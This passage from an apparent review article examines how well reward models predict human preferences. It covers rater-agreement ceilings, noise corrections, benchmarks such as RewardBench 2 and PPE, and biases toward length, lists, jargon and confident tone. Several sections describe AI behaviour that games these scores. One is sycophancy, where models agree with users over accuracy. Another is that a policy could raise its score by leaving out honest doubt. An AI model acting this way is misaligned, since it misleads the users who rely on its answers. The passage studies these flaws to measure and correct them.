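which is never negative. Rater agreement is therefore the lowest value that the ceiling can take. The two are equal only if every pair is either completely clear (q = 1) or a coin flip (q = ½).

Suppose first that the experts' pairs were like this, with a share c of clear pairs. Raters always agree on the clear pairs and agree half the time on the rest:

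0.714 = c + (1 − c)/2, so c = 0.428

A perfect predictor gets all of the 43% of comparisons with a clear preference right, and half of the other 57%, where raters choose at random. Its accuracy is therefore 71.4%. Using the majority vote of three raters as the label doesn't raise this limit, because the majority of three random choices is also random.

Now suppose instead that every pair has a better response and that each rater independently picks the wrong one at the same rate e:

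0.714 = (1 − e)² + e², so (1 − 2e)² = 0.428 and e = 0.173

A perfect predictor now matches a single rater 82.7% of the time. It matches the majority of three raters whenever at least two of them are right:

(1 − e)³ + 3e(1 − e)² = 0.566 + 0.355 = 0.921

These two cases are the extremes, and any mixture of easier and harder pairs gives a ceiling between them. Lv and colleagues tested their model on majority labels, so its ceiling is between 71% and 92%, and the model falls 6 to 26 points short. A fourth expert would match the majority of the other three 71% to 78% of the time, so the model is probably somewhat worse than another expert in either case.

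The share of unanimous pairs doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. With three raters and two options, 71.4% agreement implies that about 57% of pairs are unanimous in either case, which is close to the observed share. Agreement varied by topic, from 0.503 in law to 0.348 in the arts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This variation is evidence against a single error rate for all pairs, but it doesn't show that raters chose at random on the contested pairs.

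When people judge the same pairs twice, they also seem to be less consistent on some pairs than on others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%), though with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

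A model can agree with the majority of raters more often than the raters agree with one another. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images, and two of them gave the same grade 57.6% of the time on average. An AI judge matched the majority grade 67.9% of the time. Much of that difference comes from comparing the judge with the majority grade, since it agreed with individual graders only about as well as they agreed with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same pattern in text labelling, where language models generally agreed more closely with the majority of three people than with each person separately.

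### Five designers per pair

With five labels per pair, the two extreme cases predict different results. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers, in two groups of five, to compare posters, logos and other designs made by four image generators. The comparisons covered nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. On average across all pairs, two designers agreed 57.6% of the time. The two cases predict the following splits at that level of agreement.

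| Split among five designers | Observed | Clear pairs and coin flips | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 20.5% | 16.5% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 26.5% | 38.6% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 53.0% | 44.9% |

The observed splits are much closer to what equal error rates would produce. If error rates are equal, a perfect predictor would match a single designer about 69% of the time and the majority of five about 83% of the time.

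Zhu and colleagues propose two lower ceilings. They get 74.1% by averaging, across pairs, the share of designers who voted with the majority, so a 4–1 vote counts as 80%. They describe this as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, but the formula uses all five votes to determine the majority, so designers who voted at random would score about 69%. Leaving out the designer's own vote, and counting a 2–2 tie among the others as half right, gives 60.2%.

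Their other ceiling, 76.7%, assumes that a predictor gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs. This underestimates the achievable accuracy on 3–2 pairs if some of them reflect a real but weak preference, and overestimates it on 4–1 pairs that came about by luck. If the votes were random, this ceiling would also be about 69%, although no predictor could do better than 50%.

Nine existing systems agreed with the majority of five designers between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time. The best of them had been trained on over 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, but this training evidently did not carry over to professional design. A small model trained on the designers' own choices reached 61.1%, which is roughly how often one designer matches the other four.

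The small model was right on 65.3% of the unanimous pairs, 60.0% of the 4–1 pairs and 60.2% of the 3–2 pairs. If designers err at equal rates, a perfect predictor would be right on about 98% of the unanimous pairs, so human disagreement explains very little of the model's error on them. Researchers could test Lv and colleagues' explanation in the same way, by measuring accuracy on the pairs where all three experts agreed.

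### Correcting accuracy for noise

In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) try to calculate how accurate a model would be if the labels contained no noise. They had 203 travel experts judge 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three judgements per pair. The experts could choose either itinerary or neither, and two experts agreed 71.7% of the time. A scoring formula with 13 fitted weights matched the majority verdict on 60.3% of pairs.

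The correction assumes that each expert gives the true answer with probability r and otherwise picks one of the two wrong answers at random:

agreement = r² + (1 − r)²/2

This gives r = 0.839. The researchers then calculate how often the scoring formula would have to give the true answer to match an expert of this reliability 60.3% of the time. The result is 68.9%, which is 82% of the experts' reliability.

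The calculation treats each label as one expert's verdict, but each label was the majority verdict of three experts. Under the same assumptions, a majority verdict is right about 96% of the time, so the labels contain much less noise to correct for. Replacing 0.839 with 0.96 in the last step lowers the corrected accuracy from 68.9% to about 62%, which is 74% of the experts' reliability.

Qu and colleagues check their assumptions by predicting how often all three experts agree. They predict 59.4% and observe 59.0%. This match only weakly supports the assumptions, because if two experts agree 71.7% of the time, all three must agree close to 59% of the time unless they often give three different answers. Sampling error is also a larger problem than the correction, since the 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected accuracy runs from 53% to 67%.

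Ceilings and corrections like these are least certain when each item has few labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines this problem for emotion labels, where an estimate from only a few labels is biased and depends on the statistical method.

### Ties and contested pairs

Researchers can raise reported accuracy without changing the model by leaving out the pairs on which people were undecided. Suppose that 43% of pairs are clear and the rest are coin flips, and that a model gets 80% of the clear pairs right. Its accuracy on all pairs is

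0.43 × 0.80 + 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.63

If the researchers drop the coin flips, the same model scores 80%.

Several of these studies measured accuracy on only some of the comparisons that people were asked to make. The *DualEval* figures cover only pairs in which the voter chose a winner, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs in which the participant had called one response much better. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model gets clear preferences right, but the resulting accuracy will be higher than the model's accuracy on all the comparisons.

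Ties in the model's own scores have a similar effect. Qu and colleagues had several language models rate each itinerary from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.6 gave both itineraries the same rating in about 30% of pairs. It picked the experts' choice in 43.2% of pairs when the researchers counted these ties as wrong, and in 62.0% when they left them out.

Lv and colleagues' selection had the opposite effect. They removed reports with obvious faults and kept only the two best for each question, which left the experts and the model with closer choices. Their 65.7% would probably have been higher if they had paired good reports with bad ones, so it can't be compared directly with the 75% that Arena's model scored on decisive votes.

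## On which kinds of input has the accuracy been tested?

Most tests of reward models use written replies to a single prompt. Of the text-only benchmarks that Malik and colleagues compare, most measure correctness, meaning whether the reward model gives its highest score to the one right reply. Only a few measure agreement with the preferences of people, or of AI judges standing in for them.

A reward model can do well on a test of agreement with hurried raters but badly on a test of correctness, or the reverse. For example, a model that ranks the warm but dangerous ibuprofen reply first agrees with the hurried raters but gets the correctness test wrong. High correctness scores are useful to developers who want accurate answers, but they don't show that a model predicts human judgement.

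*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on pairs of replies in which one has a subtle but verifiable fault, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Later tests cover images (*Multimodal RewardBench 2*; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), video of robots (*TrustRoboReward*; Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) and long research reports (*DeepResearch RewardBench*; Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

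| Benchmark | Material | Source of labels | Measures | Items | Chance level | Best result, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety, reasoning | Verifiable faults | Correctness | 2,985 pairs | 50% | 97.8%, July 2025 |
| RewardBench 2 | Six domains of chat | Programs, AI judges, manual checks | Correctness | 1,865 prompts | 25% in five domains | 86.5%, July 2025 |
| RM-Bench | Chat, safety, maths, code | Correct answers | Correctness | About 4,000 pairs | 50% | 96.0%, July 2025 |
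| Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), correctness part | Knowledge, science, maths, code, instructions | Correct answers | Correctness | 2,500 prompts, five pairs each | 50% | 87.2%, July 2025 |
| PPE, preference part | Chat | People's choices | Agreement | — | 50% | 79.8%, July 2025 |
| RMB | 49 practical uses | People or AI judges | Agreement | 25,845 | 50% on pairs | 89.3%, July 2025 |
| JudgeBench | Knowledge, reasoning, maths, code | Correct answers | Correctness | — | 50% | 86.2%, July 2025 |
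| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Images, and images mixed with text | Experts | Agreement | 4,000 pairs | 50% | 75–80%, December 2025 |
| TrustRoboReward test set | Robot video | People | Agreement | 7,030; correlation on 1,000 | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of 0.55, August 2026 |
| DeepResearch RewardBench | Research reports | AI judges, with human checks | Agreement, mainly with AI judges | 331 sets of reports | 50% on pairs | 91.9% on pairs, 2026 |

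An experimental 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 has the best result in each of the first six rows. Its developers, Liu, Zeng and colleagues, measured these results themselves. They trained the model on 26 million pairs they had curated and on some of the 14 million they had discarded, swapping the preferred and rejected replies in the discarded pairs. Adding the swapped pairs improved the model's scores, which suggests that many of the original public labels were wrong by the benchmarks' standards. Newer models may have beaten some of these results.

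### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts. About 70% are questions that people had typed into chatbots and that had not appeared in any public dataset, so a reward model is unlikely to have been trained on them. They also compared the prompts with twenty widely used tests of language models and found no overlap. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones.

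| Domain | Prompts | How the team established the right answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash, June 2025 | Experimental Skywork model, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 65.7% | 87.9% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Programs | 55.3% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check of every item | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o, using written criteria | 90.9% | 97.3% |
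| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer an altered prompt | 86.7% | 99.2% |
| Ties | 102 | Manual checks | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Average | | | 77.2 | 86.5 |

The Focus domain tests whether a reward model can detect off-topic responses. A language model slightly rewrote each user's prompt, and responses to the rewritten prompt counted as wrong. The researchers checked that this method worked but did not check every item.

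In the Safety domain, each item has one response that correctly refuses the request and three that comply. A reward model that always ranked refusals first would therefore get very high accuracy, even if it couldn't distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

Ties covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. It loses marks if it strongly prefers "red" to "green".

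People wrote most of the prompts and checked some of the answers, but the benchmark contains no human preferences to predict.

The leader in June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge. The researchers tested each such model in two ways, asking it either to choose among the four responses or to rate each one separately, and reported the better result, which gives these models a small advantage. Nearly all the leading models scored lowest on precise instructions. Gemini had the highest score in that domain, 55.3%, and the leading trained reward models scored between 35% and 45%. This weakness is a little odd, since a short program can check, for example, whether an answer avoids the letter u.

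That domain has only 160 prompts, so sampling error alone can move a score by about 8 percentage points in either direction, and most of the differences between the trained models there mean little. The total is a plain average of the six domain scores, so this domain counts as much as Focus, which has 495 prompts.

A month later, Liu, Zeng and colleagues reported 84.1 for the standard version of their best 8-billion-parameter model and 86.5 for the experimental one. The Skywork researchers ran their early training experiments before Malik's team released RewardBench 2, so they are less likely to have tuned the model to it. Almost a year later, the standard version was still the highest-scoring trained scalar model in the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026). Malik and colleagues' results for prompted judges date from spring 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so current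 ones could well score higher.

### Easier and harder versions of the same test

Malik and colleagues found that reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, partly because the models had to choose among four responses instead of two. If a model gets 95% of pairs right, then on equally hard material each of the three wrong responses would outscore the right one at most 5% of the time, so the model would still pick the right response at least 85% of the time. One 70-billion-parameter model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, fell from 95.1% to 76.5%. The change in format can't explain a drop that large, so the new items must also be harder. The researchers also saw signs that some developers had tuned their models to the old items.

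Among the other text benchmarks, RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in content when the style of the answers varies. RMB covers the widest range of practical uses and separates helpfulness from harmlessness. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) counts 25,845 instances in it. Malik and colleagues class RMB as a test of agreement, a category that includes agreement with AI judges, so a high score on it is weaker evidence about people than a high score on PPE's preference part.

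JudgeBench consists of difficult questions in four subjects, and language models that reason at length do best on it overall. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 86.2%, compared with 83.4% for the experimental Skywork model. o3-mini got every coding item right, while the Skywork model got 85.7% of them. On knowledge questions the Skywork model scored higher, 79.9% to 67.5%. Long reasoning may help less when a judge doesn't know a fact.

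### Correctness scores and human preferences

PPE allows a direct comparison of correctness with agreement, because many of the same reward models have been tested for both. Wang, He and colleagues list results for more than twenty models, some from earlier papers and some from their own tests. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward both score 76.7 on RewardBench 2, but on PPE's human preferences the Nemotron model gets 64.2% of pairs right and the QRM model gets 52.3%, barely above chance. Starling-RM-34B scores only 45.5 on RewardBench 2 but predicts 62.8% of the human preferences.

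The QRM model also did poorly on PPE's correctness part (54.8%) and on RMB (53.4%), so it may transfer badly to new material, or the way the researchers ran it may have caused problems. Starling's result is harder to dismiss, because it predicted people's choices about as well as models that scored 20 or 30 points higher on RewardBench 2. A developer who used RewardBench 2 scores to choose a model for predicting human preferences could end up with a worse predictor.

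### Images, robots, agents and other languages

Hu and colleagues collected 1,000 expert-labelled pairs of responses for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, producing text and images together, and reasoning with images. The responses came from 23 models and agents. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts on 75% to 80% of pairs, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 66% to 75%, and GPT-4o, which developers have often used as a judge, on 59%. People scored over 90%. The researchers kept only pairs on which the experts largely agreed. This raises everyone's accuracy, but it also means human disagreement can't explain most of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and people.

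For robots, Wang, Zhan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to watch video and judge how well a robot had done a task. It can rate one attempt from 1 to 5 or compare two attempts and call one better or declare a tie. On comparisons it gave the same answer as the human label 83.2% of the time, where random guessing would give about 33%. On ratings it scored 76.0 out of 100, which sounds similar but is much less impressive. The formula is

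score = 100 × (1 − average error / 4)

so a score of 76.0 means that the model's ratings were off by 0.96 points on average, on a scale with only five values. If all five ratings were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would score 70.

The researchers also tested the model against finer-grained human ratings on 1,000 randomly chosen test instances. The rank correlation was 0.42 for single ratings and 0.55 for comparisons, while the earlier model RoboReward reached 0.38 and 0.49. These are moderate correlations at best. The new model's ratings and comparisons also contradicted each other on about 28% of pairs. Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, produced its 181,692 training labels, so it learned to predict people only indirectly.

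Judging software agents is a different problem because they carry out a long series of actions instead of giving a single reply. AgentRewardBench, which Malik and colleagues cite, tests automatic judgements of what agents did on the web. The reports in DeepResearch RewardBench also come partly from agents, but the judges see only the finished report, so they could reward a well-written one without knowing whether the agent had read the pages it cites.

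M-RewardBench tests reward models in languages other than English. Malik and colleagues classify it as a correctness benchmark that reuses existing prompts. It can therefore test whether a reward model still finds the right answer in another language, but not whether the model predicts the preferences of that language's speakers, which might differ on matters such as politeness or directness. None of the benchmarks in the table covers speech.

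### Scalar and generative models on unfamiliar data

Lee and colleagues compared a scalar reward model with a generative one, and the scalar model did better on test items from the same datasets as the training data. On RM-Bench, which was not in either model's training data, the generative model did better, scoring 81.3% to the scalar model's 75.7%. Lee and colleagues conclude that scalar models tend to overfit their training data and generalise less well.

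The results by subject are less clear than this conclusion.

| Test | Subject | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Chat | 71.9% | 75.0% |
| RM-Bench | Mathematics | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| RM-Bench | Code | 65.0% | 66.4% |
| RM-Bench | Safety | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| PPE correctness | General knowledge | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| PPE correctness | Mathematics | 76.1% | 85.6% |
| PPE correctness | Graduate-level science | 58.4% | 59.1% |
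| PPE correctness | Code | 59.5% | 50.0% |
| PPE correctness | Following instructions | 64.1% | 52.3% |

Mathematics accounts for almost 90% of the generative model's lead on RM-Bench. On PPE, the scalar model has the higher average accuracy (65.8% against 64.0%) because the generative model does no better than chance on code and only slightly better than chance on instructions. Writing out the reasoning evidently helps a model check a calculation, but it's much less clear that it helps with unfamiliar material in general.

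Lee and colleagues also tested the generative model before its preference training, when it was only a prompted language model. It scored 77.8% on RM-Bench and 67.2% on PPE, beating the trained scalar model on both. Preference training then raised its RM-Bench score but lowered its PPE score by about three points, so the training made the model worse at picking correct answers on some material outside the training data. The researchers ran each experiment only once, with one model size, so small differences may not replicate. Both benchmarks measure correctness, so the experiment can't show which design predicts people's judgements better on unfamiliar inputs.

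### Rewording and new domains

Adding typos to a prompt or paraphrasing a reply without changing its meaning should have little effect on people's preferences or on a reward model's ranking. reWordBench makes changes like these and measures whether reward models still pick the right reply. RM-Bench runs a related test by presenting similar content in different styles. Lee and colleagues' scalar model got 86.7% right when the styles made the choice easy and 61.6% when they made it hard. The generative model's accuracy fell less, from 86.2% to 75.9%.

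A new domain can also change which reward models score highest. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether they can judge replies for individual users, in areas such as lifestyle and the arts. The strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every area.

| Area | Standard 8-billion Skywork model | internlm2-7b-reward |
|---|---|---|
| Art and entertainment | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lifestyle and personal development | 67.0% | 71.7% |
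| Society and culture | 71.9% | 75.0% |

On RewardBench 2, the Skywork model scores 84.1 and the internlm2 model 53.4. This 30-point lead on general questions disappears in the three areas, and in two of them the Skywork model scores lower than the internlm2 model.

A measure of uncertainty could help developers identify the inputs on which a reward model is likely to be wrong. Wang, He and colleagues' model produces a spread of possible scores for each response, and they measured uncertainty by how much the spreads for two responses overlapped. When they left out the 30% of RMB's helpfulness pairs with the highest uncertainty, the model's accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. On PPE's correctness items, where the model had to choose the best of several responses, the same step raised the average by only 2.8 points. The model seems to have been wrong with high confidence more often on these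 items, so developers can't rely on low confidence to identify factual or mathematical errors.

### Long work

DeepResearch RewardBench is the best test in the table for long outputs. Liu, Zhong and colleagues took reports from AI research agents and from language models with web search, and grouped them into sets of two, three or four on the same question. They kept only sets whose reports had similar lengths and fairly close scores. On pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better report 91.9% of the time, while the best conventional reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, did so 68.1% of the time.

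This comparison favours the generative judges. Most of them were far larger than the conventional reward models, and a small one, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus, scored 50.3%. The labels also came from AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which scored the reports against detailed criteria. Annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them then removed sets on which they completely disagreed with the AI's assessment. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall average, and it belongs to the same model family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have helped it.

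Lv, Zhou and colleagues found much lower accuracy against human experts. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on only 59.9% of pairs. The two sets of reports differ, as do the methods of selecting pairs, but part of the gap is probably because language models agree with one another more easily than with people. The high figures for long reports therefore mostly show that one AI judge can predict another.

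Accuracy also varied with the number of reports being compared. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.9% on pairs to 60.1% when it had to pick the best of three, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 81.9% to 91.3%. Picking the best of three should be harder, so Gemini's rise suggests that the sets of three happened to be easier for it. No model ranked all the reports correctly in more than 61% of the sets of four, and there were only 33 of those sets.

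Even these reports are mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and only a few exceed 10,000. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained their reward models on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. An agent that works on a software project for hours can produce far more than that, and a person might need days to judge the result carefully.

### Newer models and work that raters cannot assess

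Benchmarks go out of date because their responses come from the models available when researchers built them. As policies improve, their mistakes become harder to notice, and accuracy on older, more obvious mistakes may not carry over. Results on human preferences provide some evidence of this. The two standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models predicted 70.6% and 77.3% of the choices in PPE's preference part. When Li, Huang and colleagues tested one of the family's 8-billion-parameter models on more recent Arena votes, it predicted about 62%. The prompts and voters differed as well as the chatbots. The Skywork training data also came from more than 40 public sources, and any overlap with the older test would widen the gap. Still, 62% is probably the safer guide to how well such a model would predict preferences between new chatbots' responses.

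Reward models are harder to test on work that raters cannot assess, because every benchmark needs labels. For RewardBench 2's factuality items, Malik and colleagues kept responses only when two language models agreed on whether they were accurate. This removes many unreliable labels, but it also removes the claims that are hardest to judge, and a response with an error that both models missed would count as accurate. Mathematics and code partly avoid the problem because a known answer or a program can show whether a response is correct, even when most raters could not. But these items measure correctness, not how people would have rated the answers. For a new proof or a long scientific argument, there may also be no known answer and very few people who could rate it carefully.

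## Which errors in human judgement does the model learn?

Some biases in a reward model's scores come from the people who rated its training data, but others do not. Suppose a model scores long answers higher. The raters may have favoured length itself, choosing the longer of two answers even when the extra words added nothing. They may instead have favoured thorough answers, which tend to be long. Or they may have had a slight preference for length that the reward model exaggerated.

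If raters really prefer longer responses, a reward model that gives those responses higher scores predicts their judgement correctly, and developers have to decide whether to train a system on that preference. If they don't, the model mispredicts their judgement, and a good correction could make it both less biased and more accurate.

### How paired responses separate the causes

Early evidence of length bias couldn't distinguish between these explanations. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) shows a strong correlation between the scores and lengths of 4,000 chatbot outputs, but the longer outputs may also have been better.

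A reward model's scores can rise with a feature that the model penalises. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama. This model's scores rose with length on the responses in RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27. But when the researchers made correct answers to maths problems wordier, the model became less likely to score them above wrong answers. It penalised wordiness, so the longer responses in the benchmark presumably scored higher because they had other merits.

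Researchers can isolate a feature by comparing two responses that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to increase a feature, such as wordiness, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because rewriting also changes the text in other ways. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs.

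If people usually choose the wordier of two versions of the same answer, they favour wordiness itself. If they don't, but the preferred answers in the training data tend to be wordier, then wordiness probably accompanies something else that raters like. If the training data favours wordier answers only slightly, but the reward model scores the wordier version higher much more often than people choose it, the model has exaggerated a weak pattern.

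On average, the reward models and the majority of three people chose differently on 39.4% of pairs. The amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward-model choices and −0.12 with people's choices, so people slightly disliked what the models rewarded. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because a majority of three people is a noisy label and the paper's formula counts participants' ties as not favouring the version with more of the feature.

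### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations between response length and the labels in preference datasets. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, models chose the wordier answer 60.1% of the time, a fairly mild preference.

Fein and colleagues used maths problems to separate the effect of length from that of correctness. For each problem they had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is short or wordy. The oldest model they tested, built on DeBERTa, picked the correct answer only about half the time when the two answers were similar in length, but usually picked it when it was wordy, so it was evidently responding to length rather than to the mathematics.

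Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think the curation overcorrected. A developer who assumes that reward models favour long answers and adds a length penalty could make these models worse.

### Lists and other formatting

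Lists are the clearest case of a feature that people really favour. When only one of two responses in the training data used a list, that response was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. In the controlled pairs, reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often, so the models had not exaggerated the human preference. The training-data figure is lower because ordinary responses differ in many ways at once, which makes the effect of any one feature look smaller.

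The reward models also disagreed with people on only 12.6% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. Most of this agreement comes from both sides nearly always choosing the list. If the models and the human majority had each chosen it 89.5% of the time, independently of each other, they would have disagreed on

2 × 0.895 × 0.105 = 18.8%

of pairs. The models were therefore only a little better than this at predicting which lists people would reject.

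Smaller details of style also correlate with errors. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) split RewardBench's pairs by which response had more exclamation marks. FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, was right on 90.8% of pairs where the better response had more exclamation marks and on 71.1% where it had fewer. The pairs also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap. In one of their examples, about autumn leaves, the model gave a long, neatly formatted answer that invented an "autumn hormone" a slightly higher score than a short, correct one.

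Reward models have some style preferences with no obvious human source. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of each of ten language models, compared with the others, and correlated this with the reward model's score for the response. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models' styles.

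### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that people's judgements about factual errors depended partly on how assertively a text was worded. This is a mistake about accuracy rather than a preference for a certain style, and careful checking would presumably remove much of the effect.

Reward models also respond to tone. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without this hedge to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

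In another test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which version scored highest. A useful reward model would score the high-confidence version highest on questions it ranks correctly and the low-confidence version highest on those it ranks incorrectly. The rank correlation between the highest-scoring confidence level and the model's correctness was at most 0.35, and was zero for the DeBERTa model.

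The results show that a policy could raise its score by leaving out honest expressions of doubt. The researchers did not ask people to judge these pairs, so it is unclear whether the models exaggerate a human tendency or only copy it.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. It became widely known outside research in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the main early study, found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views, and that reward models often scored responses that agreed with the user above correct ones.

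Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for sycophancy using questions that contain an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People chose the more sycophantic of two answers about half the time, and the reward models did so slightly less often. But the models' choices differed from people's on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so they were poor at predicting when people would choose the sycophantic answer.

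GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three general-purpose language models used as judges, chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who replace human labels with such models' verdicts may therefore add a bias that these human raters did not have. Newer models may behave differently.

In Fein and colleagues' test, the user's message suggests an answer to a factual question. They kept only questions whose answers the reward model ranked correctly without a suggestion, so the model's uncertainty about the question can't explain any agreement with a wrong suggestion.

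| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The Allen AI model shows the clearest deference. It nearly always accepts a correct suggestion and accepts a wrong one more than half the time. DeBERTa's 63.3% is harder to interpret. The model got all of these questions right without a suggestion, but only 60.2% of them when the user suggested the correct answer. Any suggestion seems to disturb its ranking, so it may be more unstable than deferential.

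The two models built on Llama 8B differ by almost 28 percentage points when the user is wrong. They share a base model, so the training data or procedure probably accounts for most of the difference. Even in the best result, a user's mistake changes the ranking on 23.7% of the questions that the model would otherwise get right.

### Jargon and vagueness

The reward models of Bharadwaj and colleagues disagreed with people on more than half the pairs for both jargon and vagueness, which is worse than guessing. When only one response in a training pair had jargon, the labels favoured it only 54.4% of the time. Jargon correlated less favourably with people's choices in the controlled pairs than in the training data. Jargon probably accompanied some good answers in the training data, such as expert replies to technical questions, and the models exaggerated this weak pattern.

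The models' preference for vague answers is harder to trace to the labels. They favoured answers that make many broad claims over answers that make a few specific ones, far more than people did. But the correlation between vagueness and the labels was about the same in the training data as in the controlled pairs, so the data did not obviously encourage this preference. It may come from the base model, or from other features that vague answers share, such as covering many aspects of a question.

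The training dataset merges several public collections, and language models probably produced some of its labels, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels as human choices. Some of the biases that the reward models learned from these labels may therefore not come from human judgement.

### Changing the training data

Developers can add training examples that contradict the unwanted pattern. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the original label. They fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and some ordinary votes from Chatbot Arena.

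This reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, where the models had not favoured the feature more than people did. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

This may be because the added feature appears only in the losing responses of the new pairs, so the model can learn to penalize lists when it should learn to ignore them. Developers could balance the data by also adding the feature to winning responses. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs for a related purpose, to separate content quality from wordiness.

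### Subtracting a measured bias

Correcting the reward model's scores takes less compute than changing the model itself. The simplest correction is a length penalty, which deducts a fixed amount for every character. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a flexible curve to estimate how the score varies with length, then subtracts the part of the score that length predicts.

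Shinoda and colleagues compared both corrections with their own method on RM-Bench. The better response also has the more attractive style in the benchmark's easy items, while the worse response does in its hard items. These are the results for FsfairX.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
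| Fitted curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron edit | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The fitted curve leaves the model's average accuracy on RM-Bench unchanged but reverses its bias, so the model now does much better when the correct response is the plainer one. The same correction raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 86.7% to 90.1%. A developer who looked only at these two scores would miss the reversed bias.

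One problem with the curve is that it pools responses to different prompts. Some prompts need long responses, and reward scores have no common zero point across prompts, so a pooled correlation between score and length mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. Only differences between responses to the same prompt matter when a developer picks the best of several.

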